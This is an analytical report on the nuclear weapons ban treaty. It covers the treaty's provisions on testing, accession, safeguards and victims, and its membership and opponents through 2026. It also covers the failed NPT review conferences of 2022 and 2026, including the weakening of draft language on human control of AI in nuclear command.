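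The June draft forbade "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", the wording of the 1996 test-ban treaty. The final text uses only the word "test", which is not limited to explosions and so could cover laboratory experiments and computer simulations, which some members of the working group had wanted to ban. The change also gives states two differently worded prohibitions to interpret, one in each treaty. Iran warned that the reference to testing might be abused and asked for a more definite obligation, and Colombia would have preferred a clearer clause.

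### How a nuclear-armed state could join

Under Article 2, every new party must tell the UN Secretary-General within 30 days whether it has nuclear weapons, whether it used to have them, and whether another state keeps any on its territory. The Secretary-General passes the answers to the other parties. A government with nothing to report meets this obligation with a single letter.

Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join, one of which is to eliminate its weapons programme first. After joining, a state that does this must cooperate with an international authority that verifies the elimination, and conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA within 18 months.

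The state can also join while it still has weapons. It must then take them out of operational service immediately and, within 60 days, submit a dated plan for destroying them. The international authority negotiates the plan with the state, and the parties approve it at their next meeting. Negotiations on safeguards must begin by the time the state has carried out the plan. A host country, such as a NATO member with American bombs on its soil, can also join first and have the weapons removed by a deadline.

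The negotiators left it to later meetings to name the authority, decide how it would inspect warheads and set the deadlines, which supports the Dutch complaint about verification. But states without nuclear weapons know little about dismantling them, and any detailed procedure would have had to be renegotiated once a nuclear-armed state was seriously interested. The June draft would have required former nuclear powers such as South Africa to help the IAEA verify their nuclear material, but the final rules for disarmed states apply only to those that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017.

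### Victims, withdrawal and other treaties

Article 6 requires each party to provide medical care, rehabilitation and other support to people under its jurisdiction whom nuclear use or testing has harmed, and to take measures to clean up contaminated land. Primary responsibility therefore falls on the countries where the tests took place, such as Kazakhstan, rather than on the states that conducted them. Article 7 requires other parties to help if they can, and makes any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting affected members. The states that conducted most of the tests have not joined the treaty, so this last provision does not bind them.

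The negotiators avoided several features that had weakened earlier treaties. The ban treaty needed ratification by any fifty states, so no single government could block it from taking effect, as several have done with the test ban treaty. It allows no reservations, unlike the protocols to the zone treaties. Two-thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, and none has a veto.

A party can withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, a condition taken from the NPT. But it must wait twelve months, compared with three under the NPT, and if it is at war when that period ends, it stays bound until the war is over. This wartime rule applies when a government is most likely to want nuclear weapons, although nobody could force it to wait.

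Article 18 of the ban treaty leaves a party's obligations under existing treaties unchanged "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". Singapore wanted clearer protection for existing rights and obligations and abstained. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text should have done more to affirm the NPT as the cornerstone of disarmament, a description that appears only in the preamble. A country can comply with both treaties, since the NPT does not require any state to possess nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, but the ban treaty is more likely to conflict with a military alliance.

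### Article 3 and the Additional Protocol

Article 3 sets the inspection rules for parties that have not had nuclear weapons since the treaty's adoption. Those without a comprehensive safeguards agreement must start negotiating one within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months. All of them must maintain, "at a minimum", the IAEA safeguards obligations they already had when the ban treaty took effect. A state that had an Additional Protocol on that date must keep it, so the ban treaty turns a voluntary agreement into a lasting duty, which the NPT does not do. The ban treaty does not require states without a protocol to adopt one.

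The June draft of this rule referred to the treaty's entry into force "for it", meaning for each new party separately, but the final version dropped those two words. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* therefore takes the rule to cover only protocols in force on 22 January 2021, when the treaty itself entered into force. On this reading, Article 3 does not require a state to keep a protocol it concluded later.

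States that give up nuclear weapons must accept stricter safeguards, which provide credible assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA gives this assurance only about states with an Additional Protocol, so the ban treaty in effect requires disarmed states to adopt the protocol, though it doesn't name it. The June draft included neither the comprehensive agreement nor this higher standard. In the last ten days of talks, negotiators raised the requirements for all states but did not require the protocol for those that had never had nuclear weapons.

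In *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Safeguards Standard* (2021), Carlson considers this difference unjustifiable. Inspectors do have special reasons to examine a country that has built bombs, since it has the knowledge and may have hidden material. But he points out that in a world without nuclear weapons, even a minor state could hope to become a superpower by secretly making a few, so the strongest inspections would be needed everywhere. He adds that no non-compliance case the IAEA had reported involved a state with an Additional Protocol. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government with something to hide can decline the protocol.

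Some governments that voted for the treaty were also dissatisfied. Switzerland said that parts of it were not sufficiently verifiable and put existing norms and institutions at risk. Sweden said it supported adoption because "anything else would be to evade an obligation", but that crucial elements fell short of its expectations. The Netherlands, which had joined Sweden in proposing a compulsory protocol in 2000, was also dissatisfied and voted against the treaty.

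Defenders replied that Article 3 sets a minimum and leaves every state free to accept more. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the treaty's design ensured that no state could evade the basic safeguards of the NPT. Argentina, which has no Additional Protocol, argued that verification should rest on existing institutions such as the IAEA. Carlson calls the point about a minimum "disingenuous", because a security treaty should rest on binding commitments rather than good faith. He would have preferred general language on rigorous verification to two explicit standards, and fears that holdouts will cite Article 3 as proof that they owe nothing more under the NPT. They could already cite the 2010 review conference, which had called the protocol a sovereign decision, so the ban treaty added only a little to their legal case, though its supporters missed an opportunity to weaken that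 case.

Carlson attributes the compromise to a "clearly influential" minority of negotiators and describes the result as "collateral damage" from quarrels within the NPT. His lists show that resistance to the Additional Protocol partly overlapped with support for the ban treaty. Argentina, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia had no protocol in force and voted for the ban treaty. By November 2021 Brazil had signed it and Venezuela had joined, and neither had a protocol. But 37 of the 56 parties at that time had one, so most members had already accepted the inspections that the treaty left optional.

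The supporters of stronger inspections might have had the votes to insist, since the conference could decide by a two-thirds majority. But they would have risked losing Brazil, one of the resolution's sponsors, and Egypt, a leading voice among Arab and non-aligned states, and the treaty's authority depended on broad support. A compulsory protocol would have applied equally to every state that joined, including any of the five nuclear-weapon states. The holdouts could still answer that the nuclear-armed states were not going to join, so the extra inspections would once again fall only on countries without the bomb.

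## The ban treaty in practice: members, opponents and effects, 2017–2026

The ban treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2017, and 50 states signed it that day. Honduras deposited the fiftieth ratification in October 2020, which brought the treaty into force on 22 January 2021. No nuclear-armed state or umbrella state has joined. The treaty's supporters have therefore looked for its effects mainly in public opinion, in allied governments and among investors.

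### Members, supporters and opponents

At the end of 2025 the treaty had 74 parties, and 25 other states had signed but not ratified it, according to Norwegian People's Aid. Gabon signed in September 2026, and by 30 November there were 75 parties and 26 other signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Counts of 99 or 101 parties are wrong because they include states that have only signed. Those states must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but they don't have to carry it out and might never ratify it. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) slightly overstates the number of signatories in its headline, because at least four parties, including Mongolia and Sri Lanka, acceded without signing.

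Norwegian People's Aid classifies the remaining states by their most recent UN vote on the treaty. For most of them this is a vote on the resolution, introduced in 2018, that calls on states to join. "Other supporters" voted yes and opponents voted no, while undecided states abstained or never voted. The position at the end of 2025 was as follows:

| Region | Parties | Signed only | Other supporters | Undecided | Opposed |
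|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | 15 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Americas | 26 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Asia | 14 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| Europe | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 33 |
| Oceania | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 25 | 41 | 13 | 44 |

Defence policy explains the votes better than geography does, although Europe accounts for three-quarters of the opposition. Forty-two states base their defence on nuclear weapons, either their own or an ally's, and 40 of them voted no. The other two, Australia and Belarus, count as undecided, although both governments clearly support nuclear armament. Of the 155 states with no such policy, only Argentina, Micronesia, Monaco and Ukraine are opposed. Europe stands out because it contains 29 of the 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons and three of the nine that have their own. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which belong to the European Union but not to NATO, have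 joined the treaty.

The first three columns add up to 140 supporters, or 71 per cent of all states, but some of these, including Iran and Egypt, have only voted for a resolution. Sweden and Argentina voted to adopt the treaty in 2017 but now oppose it, while Switzerland and Saudi Arabia went from voting yes to being undecided. Two undecided states became supporters in 2025, when Kyrgyzstan signed and South Sudan voted in favour.

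### The pace of joining

Norwegian People's Aid compares how quickly the ban treaty gained parties in its first years with the record of four earlier treaties: the NPT, the test-ban treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The ban treaty fell behind all four about three and a half years after opening for signature. Its pace picked up somewhat after the pandemic, and it has since gained parties roughly as fast as the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention did at the same age.

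The ban treaty has gained parties more slowly than the NPT did. The NPT had 97 parties at the end of 1975, seven and a half years after it opened for signature, whereas the ban treaty had 74 after more than eight years. Both superpowers backed the NPT and later pressed other states to join. Governments considering the ban treaty have instead faced pressure to stay out from their most powerful neighbours and trading partners.

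Growth has also slowed. Ghana was the only state to ratify in 2025. In March 2026 Norwegian People's Aid reported that Colombia, Djibouti, Mozambique and Zimbabwe were said to be close to ratifying, but the number of parties rose by only one in the first eleven months of the year. If every signatory and every other supporter joined, the treaty would have about 140 parties. It could grow much beyond that only if states changed their defence policies.

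### The opponents' case and the replies

On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, the United Kingdom and France announced that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". All five nuclear-weapon states issued a joint statement against it in October 2018. NATO's governing council did the same in December 2020, a month before the treaty took effect. The arguments in the three statements are much the same.

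#### Security conditions

Governments keep nuclear weapons because they fear attack, and the treaty's opponents say a ban does nothing to remove the causes of that fear. The deepest cuts in the American and Russian arsenals came as the Cold War ended, under treaties with inspections. Conditions in 2026 are far worse. Russia is at war with Ukraine, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February without a successor.

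South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told reporters in New York on 30 November that instability and failing arms control make disarmament more urgent, Africanews reports. He is right that the danger has grown, but that does not show how a government could disarm safely while its rival stays armed. A stronger argument is that disarmament does not always have to wait for good relations. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet medium-range missiles resulted from a thaw in the Cold War, but it also helped to end it.

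#### Deterrence

Western governments credit nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than seventy years. They fear that if democratic states gave it up while Russia, China and North Korea kept their weapons, those states would be exposed to threats they could not answer. Ukraine's experience supports this fear. The country gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for political assurances, and Russia later invaded it.

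The treaty's parties replied in a March 2025 declaration, arguing that deterrence works only because of a real risk of nuclear war, which threatens everyone's survival. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) calls the declaration the strongest condemnation of deterrence ever made in a multinational forum. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African president of the 2026 review conference, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons forever without ever using them, even by accident.

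The parties' best argument is that fallout and famine from a nuclear war would reach countries that never chose to rely on deterrence and have no say in how others practise it. The opponents say little about the security of these countries, except that these countries also benefit from peace among the great powers.

#### Verification

NATO objects that the treaty has no rigorous or clear mechanism for verification. This was largely true of the 2017 text, which left the details to later meetings. The parties have since set deadlines for disarming states and appointed a group of scientific advisers, but they have not created an inspectorate for warheads. VietnamPlus reported that delegations at the 2026 review conference were still calling for progress on a verification mechanism.

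Defenders of the treaty can reply that states without nuclear weapons should not design warhead inspections on their own, since doing so could teach them how to build warheads. This explains why the treaty lacks procedures for these inspections, but they still have to be designed.

#### Conflict with the NPT

The five nuclear-weapon states say that the treaty contradicts the NPT and risks undermining it. They fear that governments will put their effort into the newer treaty or use its inspection rules to argue against the Additional Protocol. Its members call it a complement to the NPT, and events so far support them on the main point. No state has left the NPT for the ban treaty, and members continue to take part in NPT meetings. NPT review conferences had begun to fail before the ban treaty was adopted in 2017. The objection about inspections is stronger, as Carlson's criticism of Article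 3 showed.

#### Customary law

Some international rules, called customary rules, bind states that never signed a treaty, because most states follow a practice and regard it as legally required. The five nuclear-weapon states deny that the ban treaty contributes to any such rule, and their argument is the stronger one. The states with the most relevant practice have objected consistently since before the treaty was adopted, and a state that objects from the start is generally not bound by a new customary rule. Most of the treaty's defenders accept that it does not bind outsiders. They claim that it changes what governments and the public consider acceptable, which is a political effect and has to be shown with political evidence.

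### Pressure on allies and signatories

Opponents also say that the treaty will not eliminate a single nuclear weapon, but the United States has acted as though it could do harm in other ways. In a paper sent to NATO allies in October 2016, it urged them to vote against negotiating a ban and to stay away from any negotiations that went ahead. It warned that a ban could disrupt joint nuclear planning, training and visits by nuclear-capable ships and aircraft. The two positions are compatible because a treaty could leave every warhead in place and still make it harder for allies to cooperate on using them.

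Sweden came under pressure after voting for the treaty. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported in 2017 that the American defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned his Swedish counterpart that signing would damage military cooperation. Sweden decided in 2019 not to sign for the time being. It had its own reasons, including doubts about the text it had voiced when the treaty was adopted, so the warning may not have been decisive.

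In October 2020, as the treaty approached its fiftieth ratification, the United States wrote to states that had already joined. According to the Associated Press, which obtained the letter, it told them they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw their ratifications. None did, and the fiftieth ratification came a few days later. The United States had more influence over Sweden, which depended on American military help, than over small states that had little defence cooperation to lose.

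### Meetings of the parties and their observers

The parties met three times before their first review conference. States outside the treaty may attend as observers, who can speak but cannot vote.

| Meeting | President | Umbrella states observing | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, June 2022 | Austria | Australia, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Norway | Deadlines for disarmament; Vienna Action Plan; scientific advisers |
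| New York, November–December 2023 | Mexico | Australia, Belgium, Germany, Norway | Consultations on members' own security concerns |
| New York, March 2025 | Kazakhstan | None of the 31 that vote against the treaty | Declaration against deterrence; preparations for the review conference |

The Vienna meeting filled two of the gaps left in 2017 by setting deadlines. A nuclear-armed state that joins must destroy its weapons within ten years, though the parties can extend this deadline, and a state that hosts foreign weapons must have them removed within 90 days. The Vienna Action Plan contains 50 commitments, including recruiting members, helping victims and setting up informal groups to work between meetings.

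In the consultations on security concerns, members set out how other countries' nuclear policies endanger their own countries. They did so to develop their answer to the claim that opponents take security seriously while supporters deal only in morality. The agenda of the third meeting, reproduced in a draft report (United Nations, 2025), included security concerns, scientific advice and the relationship with the NPT.

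Help for victims has moved slowly. At the third meeting, the president, Akan Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan, hoped that members would agree on practical measures, including "the idea of establishment of an international trust fund" (The Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York*, 2025). Kazakhstan, which experienced more than 450 nuclear tests during the Soviet period, leads the working group on help for victims with Kiribati, another former test site. Twenty-one months after the third meeting, the institutional arrangements for the fund were still on the agenda of the review conference.

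#### Umbrella states as observers

Germany, Norway and the other allied observers said they would not join the treaty while they belonged to a nuclear alliance. Supporters still valued their presence because it broke the 2017 boycott and let allied diplomats take part in discussions about victims, which did not conflict with NATO policy. Some of these governments also had voters and coalition partners who favoured the treaty, and attending was a way to acknowledge them without joining.

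This openness had ended by 2025, when the allies stayed away. Norwegian People's Aid links their absence to the tense security situation in Europe. Governments that wanted American protection against Russia had reason to avoid showing doubt about nuclear deterrence. The Netherlands had already stopped attending after the first meeting, and Italy had never attended.

Japan has also refused to observe, although it is the only country ever attacked with atomic bombs and has a large anti-nuclear movement. News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer* reports that the foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced on 24 November 2026 that Japan would stay away from the review conference as well. He argued that eliminating nuclear weapons required the involvement of the states that have them. Mabhongo had publicly encouraged those states to attend and called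 Japan's participation particularly important.

Asagiri (2026) notes in *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* that the government of Sanae Takaichi was considering an emergency exception to Japan's long-standing policy of keeping nuclear weapons out of the country. Japan could not make such an exception if it joined the ban treaty.

### Effects on public opinion

Supporters of a ban expected it to put democratic governments under pressure from their voters. Two survey experiments tested part of this idea by asking people about the treaty and showing some of them arguments against it.

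Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, surveyed 1,333 people in Japan. Without any counterargument, about 75 per cent wanted Japan to join the treaty, 17.7 per cent were opposed and the rest were undecided. Neither the government's policy arguments nor messages that appealed to social pressure turned a majority against the treaty.

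The same researchers found opinion easier to shift in the United States. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) surveyed 1,219 Americans. Participants also largely favoured disarmament at first, but both negative messages from the government and information about other groups' views reduced support.

The Japanese result supports the campaigners' belief that a public audience exists. It also shows how little that audience can achieve alone, since Japan has not even sent an observer to the treaty's meetings. People give an opinion on the treaty when surveyed, but few voters choose a government based on a treaty they seldom hear about. In a real debate about joining, the government could also repeat its arguments for months and warn of specific consequences for the American alliance, which a short experiment cannot reproduce.

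### Effects on investors

ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. Six months earlier, the Netherlands had cast the only vote against the treaty. ABP cited changes in society, including internationally, and the timing suggests the treaty may have influenced its decision. But Norway's state oil fund had excluded makers of nuclear weapons more than ten years earlier, so an investor could reach the same decision without the treaty.

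ICAN and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, regularly count the banks, insurers and funds that finance companies in the nuclear weapons industry. They found 306 in a report published in late 2022 and 287 in the next, in early 2024. This decline is weak evidence that the campaign is working, because institutions buy and sell shares for many reasons and most of the companies are large defence groups whose nuclear contracts are only part of their business. Since 2022 some European investors have also relaxed their limits on arms companies because of the war in Ukraine. The campaign has probably persuaded individual institutions, but there is no evidence that it has left a nuclear weapons programme short of money.

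### Effects on arsenals and alliances

Norwegian People's Aid counts warheads available for military use separately from retired ones waiting to be dismantled. The number available reached a low of 9,272 in 2017, the year the treaty was adopted, and rose to 9,745 by early 2026, an increase of about 5 per cent. The total including retired warheads still fell slightly in 2025, to 12,187, because Russia and the United States dismantled some old ones. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia expanded their arsenals that year. In March 2026 France announced its first increase in decades.

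This rise shows that the treaty has not started to reduce arsenals. It does not prove that the treaty has had no effect, because nobody knows how many warheads there would have been without it. China and India have their own rivals and plans, and the treaty does not bind them. It could have had a small restraining effect that was outweighed by much stronger pressures to build more warheads. To show this, supporters would need evidence that a government had considered a bigger increase and rejected it partly because of the treaty.

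Alliances offer a fairer test, since the campaign aimed to change the behaviour of umbrella states first. Here too, most of the evidence is against the treaty having worked. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, so both now rely on nuclear weapons for their defence. Belarus has accepted Russian nuclear weapons. Norwegian People's Aid lists seven states that in 2025 hosted foreign nuclear weapons or otherwise acted against the treaty's ban on stationing: Belarus, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. It found that 38 states, including all 33 umbrella states, assisted or encouraged activities that the treaty prohibits. Many had become more involved in nuclear exercises since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

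That invasion, which the ban treaty did not cause, is the most likely reason for these changes. But the outcome shows the limits of stigma, because even governments with strong disarmament traditions, such as Sweden's, chose nuclear protection once they felt threatened. In the same years, politicians in Germany, Poland, South Korea and Japan discussed acquiring their own nuclear weapons, which the NPT forbids.

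The best evidence of the treaty's influence is in diplomatic language. Its parties condemned all nuclear threats in June 2022, and five months later the leaders of the G20, which includes all five nuclear-weapon states, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners saw their own language in this declaration. But governments were also reacting to Russian threats over Ukraine, and Chinese and Indian diplomats had reasons to discourage those threats regardless of the treaty. The final draft at the NPT's 2026 review conference mentioned the ban treaty only a few times, according to Inter Press Service.

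### The 2026 review conference

The first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Mabhongo presiding. Its task was to assess the treaty's first five years, including the Vienna Action Plan, and agree on priorities for the next five. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam propone prioridades de acción para impulsar la prohibición de armas nucleares* reports that more than 100 parties, signatories and observers attended. Parliamentarians from around the world had their own forum on 1 December.

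Eleven days before the opening, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia had met in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. According to Asagiri, China's president, Xi Jinping, also said that nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed", repeating words he had used in 2017. China has nevertheless voted against the annual resolution supporting the ban treaty.

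In the general debate, members called for more parties, help for victims and the clean-up of contaminated land. Vietnam proposed regular contact with potential members, particularly through the nuclear-weapon-free zones, and greater use of scientists and survivors to explain what nuclear weapons do. Several participants raised the risks of using artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control, and Austria, Mexico and ICAN held a side event on the subject. Setsuko Thurlow, the Hiroshima survivor who had spoken at the treaty's adoption, called deterrence "utter insanity, illusion and delusion", as Jiji Press's *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition* reports.

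In a statement to the conference for the Arms Control Association, which is sympathetic to the treaty, Libby Flatoff credited it with strengthening norms against nuclear threats, use, testing and the stationing of weapons in allied countries. But she said that it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" and was not, by itself, an adequate response to nuclear risks (*Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit*, 2026).

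Flatoff urged members to press the United States, Russia and China to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and refrain from nuclear tests. She also wanted the United States and Russia to return to talks on a successor to New START, and all five nuclear-weapon states to hold technical talks on keeping a human in control of decisions about nuclear use. Umbrella states had proposed many of these gradual measures in 2016 as an alternative to a ban. Members can pursue them without giving up the treaty, but would again depend on negotiations among nuclear-armed states.

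The conference's outcome was still unknown on the morning of 4 December, when ICAN was inviting viewers to follow the last day's session live.

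## The failed Review Conferences of 2022 and 2026

In August 2022, Russia alone rejected the final document of the NPT review conference, over passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops occupied. At the next conference, in May 2026, the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran, and the conference president never put the text forward for adoption. Before each conference failed, the nuclear-weapon states had weakened much of the language on disarmament. The 2026 failure was the NPT's third in a row, and the ban treaty's members held their own first review conference six months later.

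### Russia's refusal in 2022

The conference met in New York from 1 to 26 August 2022 under Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, two years late because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in early March. Ukrainian staff kept it running under Russian guard. Shells hit the site while delegates were meeting, and IAEA inspectors could not reach it until September.

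In the draft final document, the parties would have expressed grave concern about military activity at or near Ukraine's nuclear plants, particularly Zaporizhzhia, and affirmed the importance of Ukrainian control over them. The draft did not name Russia, whose troops were at Zaporizhzhia. On the last day, the Russian delegate, Igor Vishnevetsky, objected to these passages as political and said the text lacked balance. Russia announced the annexation of the surrounding region a month later, so it had a strong reason not to endorse Ukraine's claim to the plant.

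On disarmament, the draft mostly repeated earlier commitments. The United States and Russia would have promised to seek a successor to New START before it expired in 2026. The parties would also have acknowledged that the ban treaty had entered into force. But the draft set no date for any reduction, and negotiators had removed a call for no-first-use policies.

Many non-nuclear-weapon states would have accepted this. Indonesia told the conference that its outcome would determine "the world's trust to multilateralism" and that the parties must not repeat the failure of 2015. Afterwards the Non-Aligned Movement (2022) said it was disappointed that the conference had failed despite its members' "constructive engagement". In 2005 leading non-aligned states had preferred no document to one that left out the thirteen steps. The 2022 draft kept the older commitments, so accepting it carried less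 risk. It would also have given these states a new American and Russian promise to cite.

Some states also had gains to protect. Kompas' *Indonesia and the New Global Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2022) describes a working paper in which Indonesia raised the question of nuclear-powered submarines. Under the AUKUS pact, the United States and the United Kingdom had agreed to help Australia, a non-nuclear-weapon state, acquire such submarines, which can use weapons-grade uranium as fuel. The draft noted the parties' interest in the subject, which had not yet appeared in any document agreed at a review conference.

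### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each country inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, eleven weeks before the next NPT review conference opened. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the two largest arsenals are without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

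At the conference, Russia and China urged Washington to consider a Russian offer to respect the old limits for another year. The United States instead proposed talks on strategic stability among all five nuclear-weapon states, pointing to China's growing arsenal. Arms Control Today reports that China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, called this an attempt to shift America's "special and primary responsibilities" onto others and said China had no interest in the proposal. China's arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but it is growing quickly, so a new treaty between Washington and Moscow alone would leave out a large part of the problem.

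### The attacks on safeguarded Iranian sites

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) dates further strikes to March and April. All three sites hit in June 2025 were under IAEA safeguards, and after the attacks inspectors could no longer keep track of the nuclear material in the country.

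The NPT has no article on attacks against nuclear plants, and Israel is not a party, so the legal case against the strikes rests mainly on the UN Charter's limits on the use of force. The attacks also raised a harder political question for the treaty, which is whether accepting inspections protects a state from attack. Non-nuclear-weapon states accept inspections partly to reassure others that they need not use force, yet two nuclear-armed states, Israel and the United States (an NPT depositary), had bombed facilities that inspectors were monitoring. The United States replied that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose and was refusing inspectors access and information.

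Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, says only non-Western delegations condemned the strikes, while France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom criticised Iran's non-compliance. This division was real but less clear-cut than he suggests. Arms Control Today reports that Iran had sharp exchanges with Gulf Arab states as well as with the United States. On the first day, the United States objected when the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran for one of more than thirty largely ceremonial vice-presidencies. Four states, including the United Arab Emirates, eventually dissociated themselves from Iran's election, according to an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026).

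### Five drafts in under three weeks

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first version of the final document, the "zero draft", early in the second week so that delegations would have more time to negotiate. Four revisions followed, the last on the night before the closing day. The text grew from 13 pages to 14 in the first revision, but the final revision was eight pages long.

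The table below compares wording from earlier drafts with the final draft. The wording is quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| American and Russian arsenals | "voluntarily maintain the limitations of the New START Treaty" | No mention of the treaty |
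| Arms control talks | "multilateralize future arms control frameworks at an early date" | "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" |
| Reducing the risk of war | "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war" | "voluntary measures" |
| Humanitarian harm | Consequences of "any use of nuclear weapons" | Consequences of "nuclear war" |
| Nuclear sharing | "longstanding and evolving" arrangements under discussion | Deleted |
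| North Korea | "reiterates its concern" about its weapons programmes | Deleted |
| Zaporizhzhia | "grave concern" about nuclear facilities in Ukraine | General language on attacks against peaceful facilities |
| AI in nuclear command | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" | "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |

#### Disarmament

The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about arms control, but Arms Control Today reports that they worked together to "methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the text. France and Russia objected that calls for urgent action ignored the strategic context. The United States and Russia opposed a call for no first use, and China disliked the passage on multilateral frameworks. None of the five objected to the New START passage in the third week, but it was gone by the third revision. Elbahtimy links its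 removal to Washington's view that the bilateral framework was no longer relevant.

Two deletions concerned long-standing grievances. One removed the zero draft's principle that the treaty's indefinite extension did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, which non-aligned states had been asserting since 1995. The other removed concern about "any use" of nuclear weapons, the phrase in the 2010 final document on which the humanitarian campaign was built. "Nuclear war" is narrower, since a government could argue that it doesn't include a single strike.

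The non-nuclear-weapon states also won some points. France and the United States had opposed even a neutral reference to the ban treaty, but the final draft kept one. Most members also defeated an American attempt to remove support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and the draft still called on the nuclear-weapon states to ratify it. Rauf calls the deletion of a reference to the "norm" against testing "an active permission structure" for new tests, but this is an exaggeration given the passages that remained.

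His main charge is better founded, since the United Nations account lists many of the same losses, including criticism of growing arsenals and stronger language on security assurances. The sources differ over how the final draft treated the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Rauf says it only "recalled" them, while Kimball writes that it would have reaffirmed support for them. The difference matters because a state that had disowned those commitments could more easily accept a draft that only recalled them.

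#### Nuclear sharing, North Korea and Zaporizhzhia

Under NATO's nuclear sharing, the United States keeps an estimated 100 bombs in five allied countries, and some of those countries' pilots train to drop them. Iran and other non-aligned states regard this as a breach of Articles I and II of the NPT. NATO members answer that the arrangements are older than the treaty and remain under American control. They resisted the earlier drafts, which noted only that the issue was under discussion, and some wanted the document to credit such arrangements with discouraging allies from building their own bombs.

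Arms Control Today reports that the paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia were removed apparently because Russia objected. The Zaporizhzhia paragraph in the third revision had already avoided saying who controlled the plant. It recalled five safety principles set out by the IAEA's director general, such as not firing at the plant or from it. Removing it spared the conference a repeat of 2022 but angered several European governments. Japan and South Korea were unhappy to lose the paragraph on North Korea.

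#### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command and control is the system through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. The zero draft referred to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons and to reducing the risk of interference with command systems. Several states asked for more specific language on artificial intelligence, and the first revision added a reference to its risks. The second revision would have had the parties call for human control "at all times". The third revision reduced all this to a generic item on a list of topics for discussion, and that item remained in the final draft.

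Rauf says that Russia alone opposed the passages on AI. The United Nations account doesn't identify who objected, but his claim is plausible. France, the United Kingdom and the United States publicly committed themselves to human control in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the principle in November 2024. If he is right, one government's objection was enough to remove a principle that the other four had already accepted.

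### The impasse over paragraph 15

The zero draft contained long passages on Iran's unresolved safeguards problems and also noted "the grave concerns expressed at the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities". The United States opposed the reference to the attacks, and the first revision replaced it with a general appeal not to attack peaceful nuclear facilities. That revision still mentioned undeclared nuclear material in Iran but supported a "diplomatic solution". Iran would not accept any reference to concerns about its programme.

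Viet's third revision dropped the references to a diplomatic solution and undeclared material, and instead stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". In the final draft, this statement became part of paragraph 15, the only paragraph in brackets. The rest of that paragraph expressed serious concern about safeguards violations in general and called for a prompt return to compliance.

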